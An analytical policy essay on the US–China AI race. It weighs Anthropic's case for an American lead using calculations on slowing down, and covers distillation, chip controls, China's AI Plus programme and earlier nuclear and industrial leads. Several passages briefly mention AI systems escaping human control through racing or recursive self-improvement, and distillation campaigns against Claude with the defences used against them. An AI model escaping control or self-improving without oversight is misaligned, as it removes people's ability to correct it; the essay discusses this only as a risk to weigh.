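Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives part of the evidence: Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that models could barely write a coherent line four years earlier.

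The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a research project's time, and AI makes this part ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its former time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.7, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with Amodei's account if the speed-up is recent or less than twofold.

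More compute speeds up research, but with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. Research speed would rise roughly with the square root of compute, since √3.5 ≈ 1.9. The estimate supports Anthropic's claim that an advantage in chips can grow into an advantage in models, but the effect is much weaker than monthly doubling would require.

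In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding describes another obstacle, the need to reorganise work around AI. OpenAI had three engineers build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became creating conditions in which AI agents could be useful. If a small team at a leading AI company needed such changes, larger organisations will probably take longer to adapt. This is weaker evidence against a sudden acceleration inside the AI companies themselves, because they have the most practice with AI.

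Amodei said in November that AI couldn't yet build its successor without human help but might soon be able to. Freedom Bunker reports that he called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Anthropic therefore wants slow progress on the same technology that would make a lead decisive.

### How much slowing a lead can pay for

Measure the lead by how many months the rival would need, at its normal speed, to reach the leader's current level. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its normal speed and the rival doesn't slow, a lead of L months lasts for

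T = L / (1 − s) months.

A lead of L months allows at most L months of delay, as Amodei recognises. If the leader halves its speed, an eight-month lead lasts 16 months and a four-month lead lasts eight. In those 16 months, the leader makes eight months' worth of progress, so it gains eight months for safety work. It would gain the same eight months at any other reduced speed, or by stopping completely, which would use up the lead in eight months.

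He also believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If China keeps going at full speed, the present lead is too short to allow that extra time, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would match it almost exactly. Anthropic could therefore give a better answer than "as large as possible" when asked how large a lead it wants.

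The delays so far have been much shorter. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker, he called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is a small part of the lead over China but could be half of one over OpenAI or Google. Competition from other American companies therefore limits Anthropic's caution more than Chinese competition does, and a bigger lead over China would not remove that limit. That is why Amodei also wants companies in democracies to coordinate.

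In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risks from AI depends on how developers build it and societies govern it. Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per generation hopelessly inadequate. If AI needed six more generations to become dangerously capable, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, longer than the present lead over China. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could continue their research with older models while they waited. Still,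 a rule strict enough to satisfy Häggström might cause a delay longer than the lead, at least if China did not slow down too.

### If the follower slows too

China might have to take notice. Its companies gain from distillation and from copying methods that American companies have already tested, so they would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. Suppose that a share d of the rival's progress depends on the leader's. When the leader slows to speed s, the rival slows to (1 − d) + ds, and the lead lasts for

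T = L / ((1 − d)(1 − s)) months.

If America slows to half speed and China's progress doesn't depend on America's, an 8-month American lead lasts 16 months. That gives America 8 extra months for safety work. If half of China's progress depends on America's, the lead lasts 32 months and America gains 16 extra months. If all of China's progress depends on America's, the lead never runs out.

ChinaTalk suggests that copying American work plausibly halves Chinese companies' lag. It cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk also counts other kinds of copying and concludes that Chinese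 companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow.

IFP's figure is based on little direct evidence, mainly DeepSeek's own experiments with distilling its R1 model. Copying could also more plausibly bring a follower close to the leader than carry it past. If American progress stopped, Chinese companies might nearly catch up within months and then find the next step much slower. How long a delay America could accept therefore depends on whether it aims to stay well ahead or only to avoid falling behind.

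ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion for limits on compute. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling contributes equally, a doubling is worth a little over three months. American companies could then give up half their compute and lose about three months of their underlying lead. Another option is to keep building models but release them later. This would deprive followers of new models to copy, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, since development would continue inside the companies.

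### Evidence on distillation

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. ChinaTalk reports that in February the company disclosed that Chinese developers had conducted 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them in a MiniMax campaign focused on coding. In September, Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and said that Xiaomi had collected its customers' coding sessions. The three US security agencies made their accusation on 8 September, and Beijing denied it.

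Anthropic also cites people in China. An article in a state-owned publication described distillation of American models as a "back door" on which Chinese developers depend, and a former ByteDance researcher called it a shortcut that saves companies from building their own data pipelines. Such admissions are more persuasive than a competitor's accusations, although Anthropic chose which ones to quote. Together with the disclosures, they are strong evidence that large-scale distillation is happening. They don't establish how many months Chinese developers gain from it, because the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model learned from them.

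Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to stop it by hiding their models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%, while OpenAI says testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because many of the steps run on the customer's own computer, where a Chinese developer can record them and test the code.

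If the defences work and distillation helps as much as IFP estimates, the Chinese lag should grow towards a year over the next few generations of models. If the lag stays the same, either the defences have failed or IFP's estimate was too high.

However, stopping distillation may not give America more room to slow down. A leader 7 months ahead of a rival that depends on it for half its progress can delay for a total of 7/(1 − 0.5) = 14 months before the rival catches up, the same as a leader 14 months ahead of a fully independent rival. A longer lag would still give defenders more time before a dangerous capability became available to everyone.

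Parrack warns that the American lead is largely an illusion if China can steal a model's weights, and that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government. He sees this as another reason to slow down, which would give them time to improve their security.

### Chip controls

Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary. Parrack puts it at 9 to 1 for the two countries, while IFP's figure of 16 to 1 covers only the leading companies. Anthropic cites a study's projection of 11 to 1 if the United States strengthens its controls. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese executives have called the shortage of chips a serious constraint.

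China gets around the controls in several ways. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is possible because American law controls the sale of chips but not remote access to them. According to ChinaTalk, that access may soon end. On 30 November, Amodei was still asking for limits on remote access, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

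The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though it is unclear by how much. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected them to matter less. He thought China could probably make enough slightly older chips, and that electricity and construction would be the main limits on the largest data centres. The shortages since then fit Anthropic's view better than his.

Ding is mainly concerned about the long term. Controls give China a reason to develop its own chips and supply chains, which would make later controls useless. They may also damage cooperation on safety, particularly if governments want to verify an agreement with monitoring devices built into chips. Anthropic replies that China began its largest programmes for chip independence before the controls existed, and that there is little sign they are succeeding. This reply is convincing for the next two years but less so for the next ten.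 If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the harms Ding describes may come too late to matter.

### Talent, electricity and data

Some Americans worry that China's other advantages will let it catch up, however large the current gap is. Qian calls these worries the "but China" bundle and argues that most of them concern things that matter little for frontier models.

Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, though people who worry about talent point to prominent researchers who have returned to China, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Leading Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. These figures are good evidence against a mass return, but they are less informative about researchers who trained in China and never left.

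China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry accounts for almost two-thirds of China's consumption, and power is useless for AI without chips. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips. Qian's conclusion is sound while chips are the main constraint, but abundant electricity would become important if China had enough chips.

Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and large Chinese platforms keep their material from outsiders and from one another. Developers in both countries mostly train on the same, largely Western internet. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. In the same estimate, post-training, which uses specialised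 tasks and feedback, rose from about 5% to 55%. China's industry for producing post-training data is much less developed.

Qian believes that these worries persist because they come from anxiety about losing rather than from measurements. Someone who doubts the benchmarks can always point to factories or open-weight models, so no score will ever prove that America is far enough ahead. Telling the government to "get ahead first" then becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

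Anthropic could reply that a shortage of chips may not last and that it is prudent to keep some of the lead in reserve. But a reserve is useful only if the country holding it is willing to use it. The calculation above suggests setting a limit by estimating how much time the safety work needs and how far China would also slow down. Amodei's "extra year or two" is a rough estimate of the time needed. Governments that want a larger lead before they regulate AI ought to say what they would do with it.

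### Ding's objections to the 2028 paper

Ding accuses Anthropic of treating seven unproven assumptions as dogma, including when transformative AI will arrive. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI to become smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and 16 months later Anthropic's date for transformative AI was 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. But a forecast can be late and still roughly right, and models improved a great deal in those 16 months. The delay is a better argument against treating 2026 as the last chance to secure a lead than against the forecast itself.

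He also doubts Anthropic's claim that an army could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". The paper cites a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform armies. Anthropic can point to Firefox as evidence that some AI capabilities are useful within a month, but AI bug-finding is unusually easy to adopt because the whole task is software. Anthropic's claim is plausible for hacking but much less plausible for an army as a whole.

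Ding also does not accept that China would be better than America at using AI if its models were equally good. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's army and industry share technology less efficiently than America's do. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's second scenario, in which China makes up for weaker models through faster adoption. Anthropic can answer that Beijing is now promoting AI heavily, though this does not guarantee faster adoption.

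Ding calls the two scenarios a false choice. Companies already mix American and Chinese technology. For example, the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. He also rejects the idea that exporting Chinese AI would spread authoritarian rule, noting that many people once wrongly expected the internet to spread democracy. Anthropic's fear of repression inside China is easier to defend, because the Chinese government already uses AI for surveillance and censorship.

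He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues on the danger of a close race. When each team knows only its own progress, adding more teams increases the danger at low levels of capability but can reduce it at high levels. This weakens the claim that close competition always harms safety. However, Amodei's description of six weeks as a substantial sacrifice is first-hand evidence that close competitors give up a lot by being cautious. He has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but the pressure he describes is plausible.

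Ding's other two objections concern distillation and whether the Chinese government would get first access to a model like Mythos. On distillation, he notes that Anthropic is an odd defender of intellectual property, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. That is a fair point about Anthropic's consistency, but it doesn't affect how much Chinese companies gain from distillation.

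One of Ding's readers replied that Ding had hardly considered that AI might improve very rapidly through recursive self-improvement. This is the strongest reply available to Anthropic. Evidence about electricity or cloud computing is a weaker guide if AI systems can do much of the work of adopting AI. But Anthropic would then need better evidence that this acceleration is coming by 2028, since its policies depend on that timing.

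### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a different kind of objection. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first determine most of one's decisions about AI, and argue that this isn't even in the winner's interest. In their analysis, the case for racing rests on four assumptions:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Controlling it while competitors don't gives a decisive strategic advantage.
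3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing or probably will.

If all four hold, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each country 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both race than if neither does.

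In their first reply, they grant all four assumptions. Racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including AI systems escaping human control, misuse by whoever controls them, and war. The points don't account for these risks. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra danger lowers each country's score by 1.5 points if either one races.

| | The other country does not race | The other country races |
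|---|---|---|
| You do not race | 3 | −1.5 |
| You race | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A country now does best by copying its rival, so it should race only if it expects the rival to race. If a second racer added more than 2 further points of danger, racing would be a mistake even against a rival that races. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a country's beliefs about its rival matter so much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes rivals more likely to race, while cooperation and careful deterrence can make them less likely to. They also question whether being first would bring complete domination.

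Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be unstable because a country that cheated for a few months might gain a permanent advantage. He preferred to win first and then offer China a share of the benefits if it accepted safety rules. But if China also believed it was about to lose permanently, it would have a reason to attack before then. Aschenbrenner himself mentions the possibility of last-ditch military action. Bauschard similarly asks Amodei how China would react to the overwhelming advantage he wants.

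The argument applies less directly to Anthropic, which says that the competition has no finish line and wants American companies to slow down together. But Anthropic also wants to slow its rival as much as possible, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider one of the two priorities of a country that races. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic tries to lead by example on safety while racing towards superintelligence, which encourages other companies to do both.

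### Who benefits from the argument

Anthropic would gain commercially from much of what it recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, rules against distillation protect its main product, and the government would promote American AI abroad. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November. Ding adds that many of the experts best qualified to criticise its paper now work for Anthropic or hope to.

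Other companies have used the same rivalry to argue for different policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American technology would let Chinese competitors get ahead, and that the investor Marc Andreessen cited the Chinese threat to argue against AI safety regulation. Defence contractors cited it to argue for more military AI. Anthropic uses the rivalry to support chip controls, while also asking for rules that would restrict its own work.

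Its opponents have interests too. Chip companies would sell more if Washington relaxed the controls. Brivael Le Pogam, who attacked Amodei's proposed law because he thought it would let established companies write the rules, runs an AI startup. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), and Beijing would like to buy better chips.

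Anthropic's claims deserve the most suspicion when only the company can check them, as with how much its new defences have reduced distillation. Its estimate that America has far more compute has support from outside the company, including from people who use it to argue that the United States can safely slow down.

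## China's AI Plus programme and the claim that China is racing to AGI

Much of the case for an American lead depends on the assumption that China is also trying to build AGI and might get there first. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* observes that the idea of a race depends on it too. China's government and its companies have different aims, and the aims of one are weak evidence about the aims of the other, though American officials often speak of China as a single competitor.

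### What AI Plus asks for

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, told every province and ministry to spread AI through the economy and society. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

| Year | Target |
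|---|---|
| 2027 | A "penetration rate" above 70% for smart devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | A rate above 90%, with AI a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 | A fully "intelligent economy and smart society" |

The State Council doesn't explain how officials should measure these rates. Most of its instructions are practical, such as using AI to help breed crops, diagnose patients, care for the elderly and plan cities. It also encourages universities to give course credit for open-source work. A follow-up plan for manufacturing aims to create two or three globally influential companies and select 1,000 others as examples, according to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

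AI Plus doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and it sets no target for how capable Chinese models should become. But it calls for new model architectures, breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and the exploration of AI's "uncharted territories". A laboratory trying to build AGI would want all of these. The omission is good evidence that AGI isn't the programme's purpose, but the programme could still help AGI research.

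Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve many industries and services, rather than to achieve AGI. In his account, China concentrates on making models efficient, getting people to use them and building them into physical products such as robots and cars. The only effort he compares to the Manhattan Project is China's attempt to make its own chips. Chan still wants the United States to keep its lead and restrict sales of the best chips.

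China's main economic planning body has described AI in similar terms, comparing it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in an article cited by Transformer. Countries compete over technologies like these, but the competition has no point at which one country wins.

### AGI in state plans and laboratories

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues instead that Beijing is combining the pursuit of AGI with the spread of AI through the economy. It traces the interest in AGI to the government's 2017 AI plan.

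That reading depends partly on a translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a tool with many uses. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that it was safe to assume the milder meaning in 2017 but no longer is. In March 2026, the government's 15th Five-Year Plan called for exploring ways to develop AGI and listed "general-purpose large models" separately. There would have been little reason to list both if they meant the same thing.

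The commitment is still modest. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and promising to explore AGI falls well short of deciding to build it first. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is near and will transform everything.

Some scientists who want to build AGI have access to China's leaders. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines able to act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. The state also backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. CSET reports that the institute openly aims to build AGI but has chosen not to pursue it through very large language models. In another study, CSET examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most covered routine applications,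 but enough dealt with precursors to AGI that CSET concluded China's claims to be working on it were genuine.

This is solid evidence that the Chinese state funds AGI research, but much weaker evidence of a race, because governments fund many lines of research without trying to finish first. The Jamestown Foundation also relies on a remark by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu can speak for Alibaba, but his remark is poor evidence of what the Communist Party's leaders believe.

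Robotics spending is particularly hard to interpret because the same grant might support both factory automation and progress towards AGI. Chan reports that "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, is a key target of a $138 billion national venture capital fund. Many leading Chinese scientists believe that AI needs a body to become generally intelligent, because it has to learn by acting in the physical world. Qian suspects that the government mostly wants robots to make up for a shrinking workforce, while scientists present their AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus. If she is right, the government could fund AGI research without having decided to pursue AGI.

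A state-led race would probably require the government to pool the country's scarce computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes capability spread across dozens of companies. Even the food-delivery company Meituan has built a competitive model, trained entirely on Chinese chips. This dispersal makes the industry hard for a rival to disable, but a government racing towards a single goal wouldn't normally organise its industry this way.

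### What companies want and what they can afford

Several Chinese companies aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2025 that his company was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and other kinds of input. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu (Z.ai), describes building a "brain" and then giving it hands and feet, so that it can learn from the results of its actions. Zhang said this shortly before his company sold shares to the public, so he had a commercial reason to sound ambitious. But academics with no commercial interest describe similar designs, so the talk of AGI is less likely to be only marketing.

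Qian lists Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax among the companies investing heavily in coding agents, the technology that American developers expect to automate AI research. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, about the share that Anthropic reports. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, but Qian argues that by most technical readings both were attempting it. Western analysts who search Chinese documents for the words "AGI" or "superintelligence" would miss this work.

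Whatever their ambitions, Chinese AI companies have much less to spend on computing power than their American rivals. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's annual figure. Chinese startups have far less than Alibaba. Transformer estimates that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including from its share sale, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Much of the American spending pays for serving customers, so these figures overstate the difference in spending on AGI research, but the gap is too large for that to account for all of it.

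The shortage may also influence what Chinese researchers believe. If AGI depends mainly on compute, they are likely to lose, whereas a route through robots and factories would favour China. Qian thinks this incentive, the government's priorities and sincere scientific conviction have developed together. She makes the same point about American companies, which have plenty of chips and believe that chips matter most.

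A company can therefore want AGI without being likely to build it first. The premise that "the rival is trying to arrive first" is partly true of DeepSeek and Alibaba, less clearly true of Moonshot, and poorly supported for the Chinese state.

### Military and security uses

Beijing could still use AI in harmful ways if it gave up on AGI. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. AI Plus includes police early-warning systems and calls for a greater ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security".

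The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. This may be true, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because an army can download an open-weight model without any relationship with its developer. Anthropic says that China's army uses DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles.

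Such uses don't depend on AGI, so while they give American officials a reason to care about the capability gap, they are not evidence of a race to AGI.

### How the race took hold in Washington

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Amodei, by contrast, warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to the Cairo Review.

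In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many policymakers then came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. By 2024, a congressional advisory commission was recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note.

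The Trump administration still described a race with China but defined winning differently. One of its AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that America would win if the world ran on American technology. He preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips, whereas the Biden administration had tried to keep the best chips out of China. Both administrations used the rivalry with China to justify their policies, though those policies were nearly opposite and the Trump administration did not have much belief in AGI.

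Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case against this account in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his central claim that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. Many of the people telling it stand to gain from investment or looser rules. The existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

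He considers it plausible that AI will eventually let its leading developer keep an advantage indefinitely, but he disputes that China is already competing for that advantage. The history supports his account of how the story began, since there is no sign of the Chinese project that Altman described in 2017. The phrase "remains a fiction" is harder to defend now that AGI appears in a Five-Year Plan and several Chinese companies name it as their goal.

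The history published in Transformer is not independent confirmation, because its author co-wrote the underlying paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. But Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported organisations that helped shape Biden's policy, so it was probably not protecting its funder.

### The race as an argument against regulation

DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said R1 showed that "President Trump was right to rescind the Biden EO". He argued that Biden had used the order to hold American companies back without asking whether China would restrict its own.

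This inference is weak. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes the order as imposing basic safety reporting requirements, and Sacks gave no evidence that filing reports had reduced American developers' lead. China was also regulating AI. Its 2023 rules already required security assessments for some public services, and AI Plus calls for better laws and assessment systems as well as faster adoption.

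Others have used the claim of a race in the same way. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests before release would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, lobbyists cited China when they asked Congress for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House passed the measure, but it never became law. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

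In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He doesn't dispute that AI matters to national security, but asks whether loosening the rules would make a country safer. For that to happen, he argues, a lead must last, regulation must slow developers down substantially, and the speed gained must be worth more than the safety lost.

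A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Let m be the months of lead that a country gains by loosening its rules, v the security value of each month, and ΔH the increase in expected harm. Deregulation makes the country safer only if

v × m > ΔH.

If leads disappear quickly, v is small, and if sensible rules hardly slow anyone down, m is small. If the deregulation is mutual, so that both countries loosen their rules and speed up equally, m is zero for each of them, but both still bear the extra harm.

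On the first point, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages are a poor measure of a lead, and Chinese models still trail by about six to eight months. Arbel and Tokson give a better example. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret when it released the model in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. A leader can therefore lose a particular advantage within months but keep its overall lead because it has moved on to something else.

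On the second point, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can even speed up innovation, as environmental standards did for electric cars. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. This supports the claim that good rules needn't hold developers back much, but not that AI rules would make them faster. The delay also depends on the rule. A reporting duty might take days, while the wait that Amodei proposes between generations of models could add up to three months each time.

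His third point is most persuasive for dangers that come from the leading developers, because racing ahead gives America no protection against its own AI agents escaping control. The point is less persuasive for dangers from Chinese open-weight models, which American rules can't reach directly, though those rules might still delay the capabilities that Chinese developers later copy.

There is some evidence that the effect crosses borders. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it fits Abiri's argument.

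### If Beijing changes course

Someone who accepts all of this could still want the United States to lead. A government's intentions can change within months, but chips, data centres and expertise take years to build. If the United States waited for clear proof that China was racing, it might be too late to create an advantage. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the situation could be very different once the Chinese Communist Party mobilised, and Qian takes that possibility seriously, though she doesn't think it has happened.

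How much warning America would have depends on how quickly China could mobilise. Suppose that China is eight months behind, needs a year to prepare, and then advances 1.5 times as fast as the United States. The lead would run out after

12 + 8 / (1.5 − 1) = 28 months.

If China needed only six months of preparation and then moved at twice the American speed, the American lead would run out after 14 months. These speeds are invented, but they show that a lead gives a country time even against a rival that later decides to speed up.

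China's effort to make its own chips gives a rough idea of how long mobilisation takes. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. After American controls made self-sufficiency a national priority, Chinese chips reached 41% of the market in 2025, according to Chan. The Chinese government achieved a lot in about three years, but part of the shift happened because Nvidia could no longer sell its best products in China, and each Chinese chip is still likely to be much less powerful than Nvidia's latest. Catching up in AI itself might take less time, because ideas spread faster than factories can be built.

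This is a good argument for keeping a lead in reserve and watching for signs of mobilisation, such as a government effort to pool computing power. It doesn't support abandoning safety rules now, because the possibility that China will race later doesn't make every rule a serious burden today.

The insurance could also provoke the race it is meant to guard against. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks like aggression to the other and prompts a response. China's reaction to the chip controls is a partial precedent. The Trump administration introduced its plan by announcing that it intended to dominate. A government that wants a reserve without provoking a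 race would do better to avoid such announcements.

### Two names for one dialogue

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, their governments gave different names to the same talks. On the 25th, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The Chinese name fits a government that treats AI as a broad economic technology, while the American one suggests a contest over something far more powerful. But governments also choose names for diplomatic reasons. Axios and Reuters reported that, according to the American side, both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", and that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. The American name also does not prove that Washington expects superintelligence soon, since Krishnan has dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent.

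The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November. Meanwhile, Beijing's position has become less clear. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi again presented AI as a public good and praised open source, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Chinese developers there reported no official pressure to stop publishing their models. But in October, the commerce ministry proposed its export ban on AI tools for cyberattacks, which brings Beijing closer to the American view that the best models are strategic assets. The proposal is not evidence that China has begun racing to AGI, because a government has good reason to control a powerful hacking tool whether or not it expects AGI.

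## What earlier technological leads did for national power

The argument for an American lead also assumes that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting power. Nobody can test this directly because no country has built AGI, but countries have held large technological leads before. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it gained less from them than its leaders had hoped. Britain used an industrial lead to impose terms on China in 1842. Germany led the world in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States became the larger industrial power.

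### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria. It also let the United States send most of its soldiers home and still promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend Western Europe against a larger Soviet army.

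The American atomic monopoly didn't stop Stalin from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they couldn't carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal saved the city. The bomb may have made Stalin more careful, since his forces never shot down the transport planes, but he didn't give up anything he already held.

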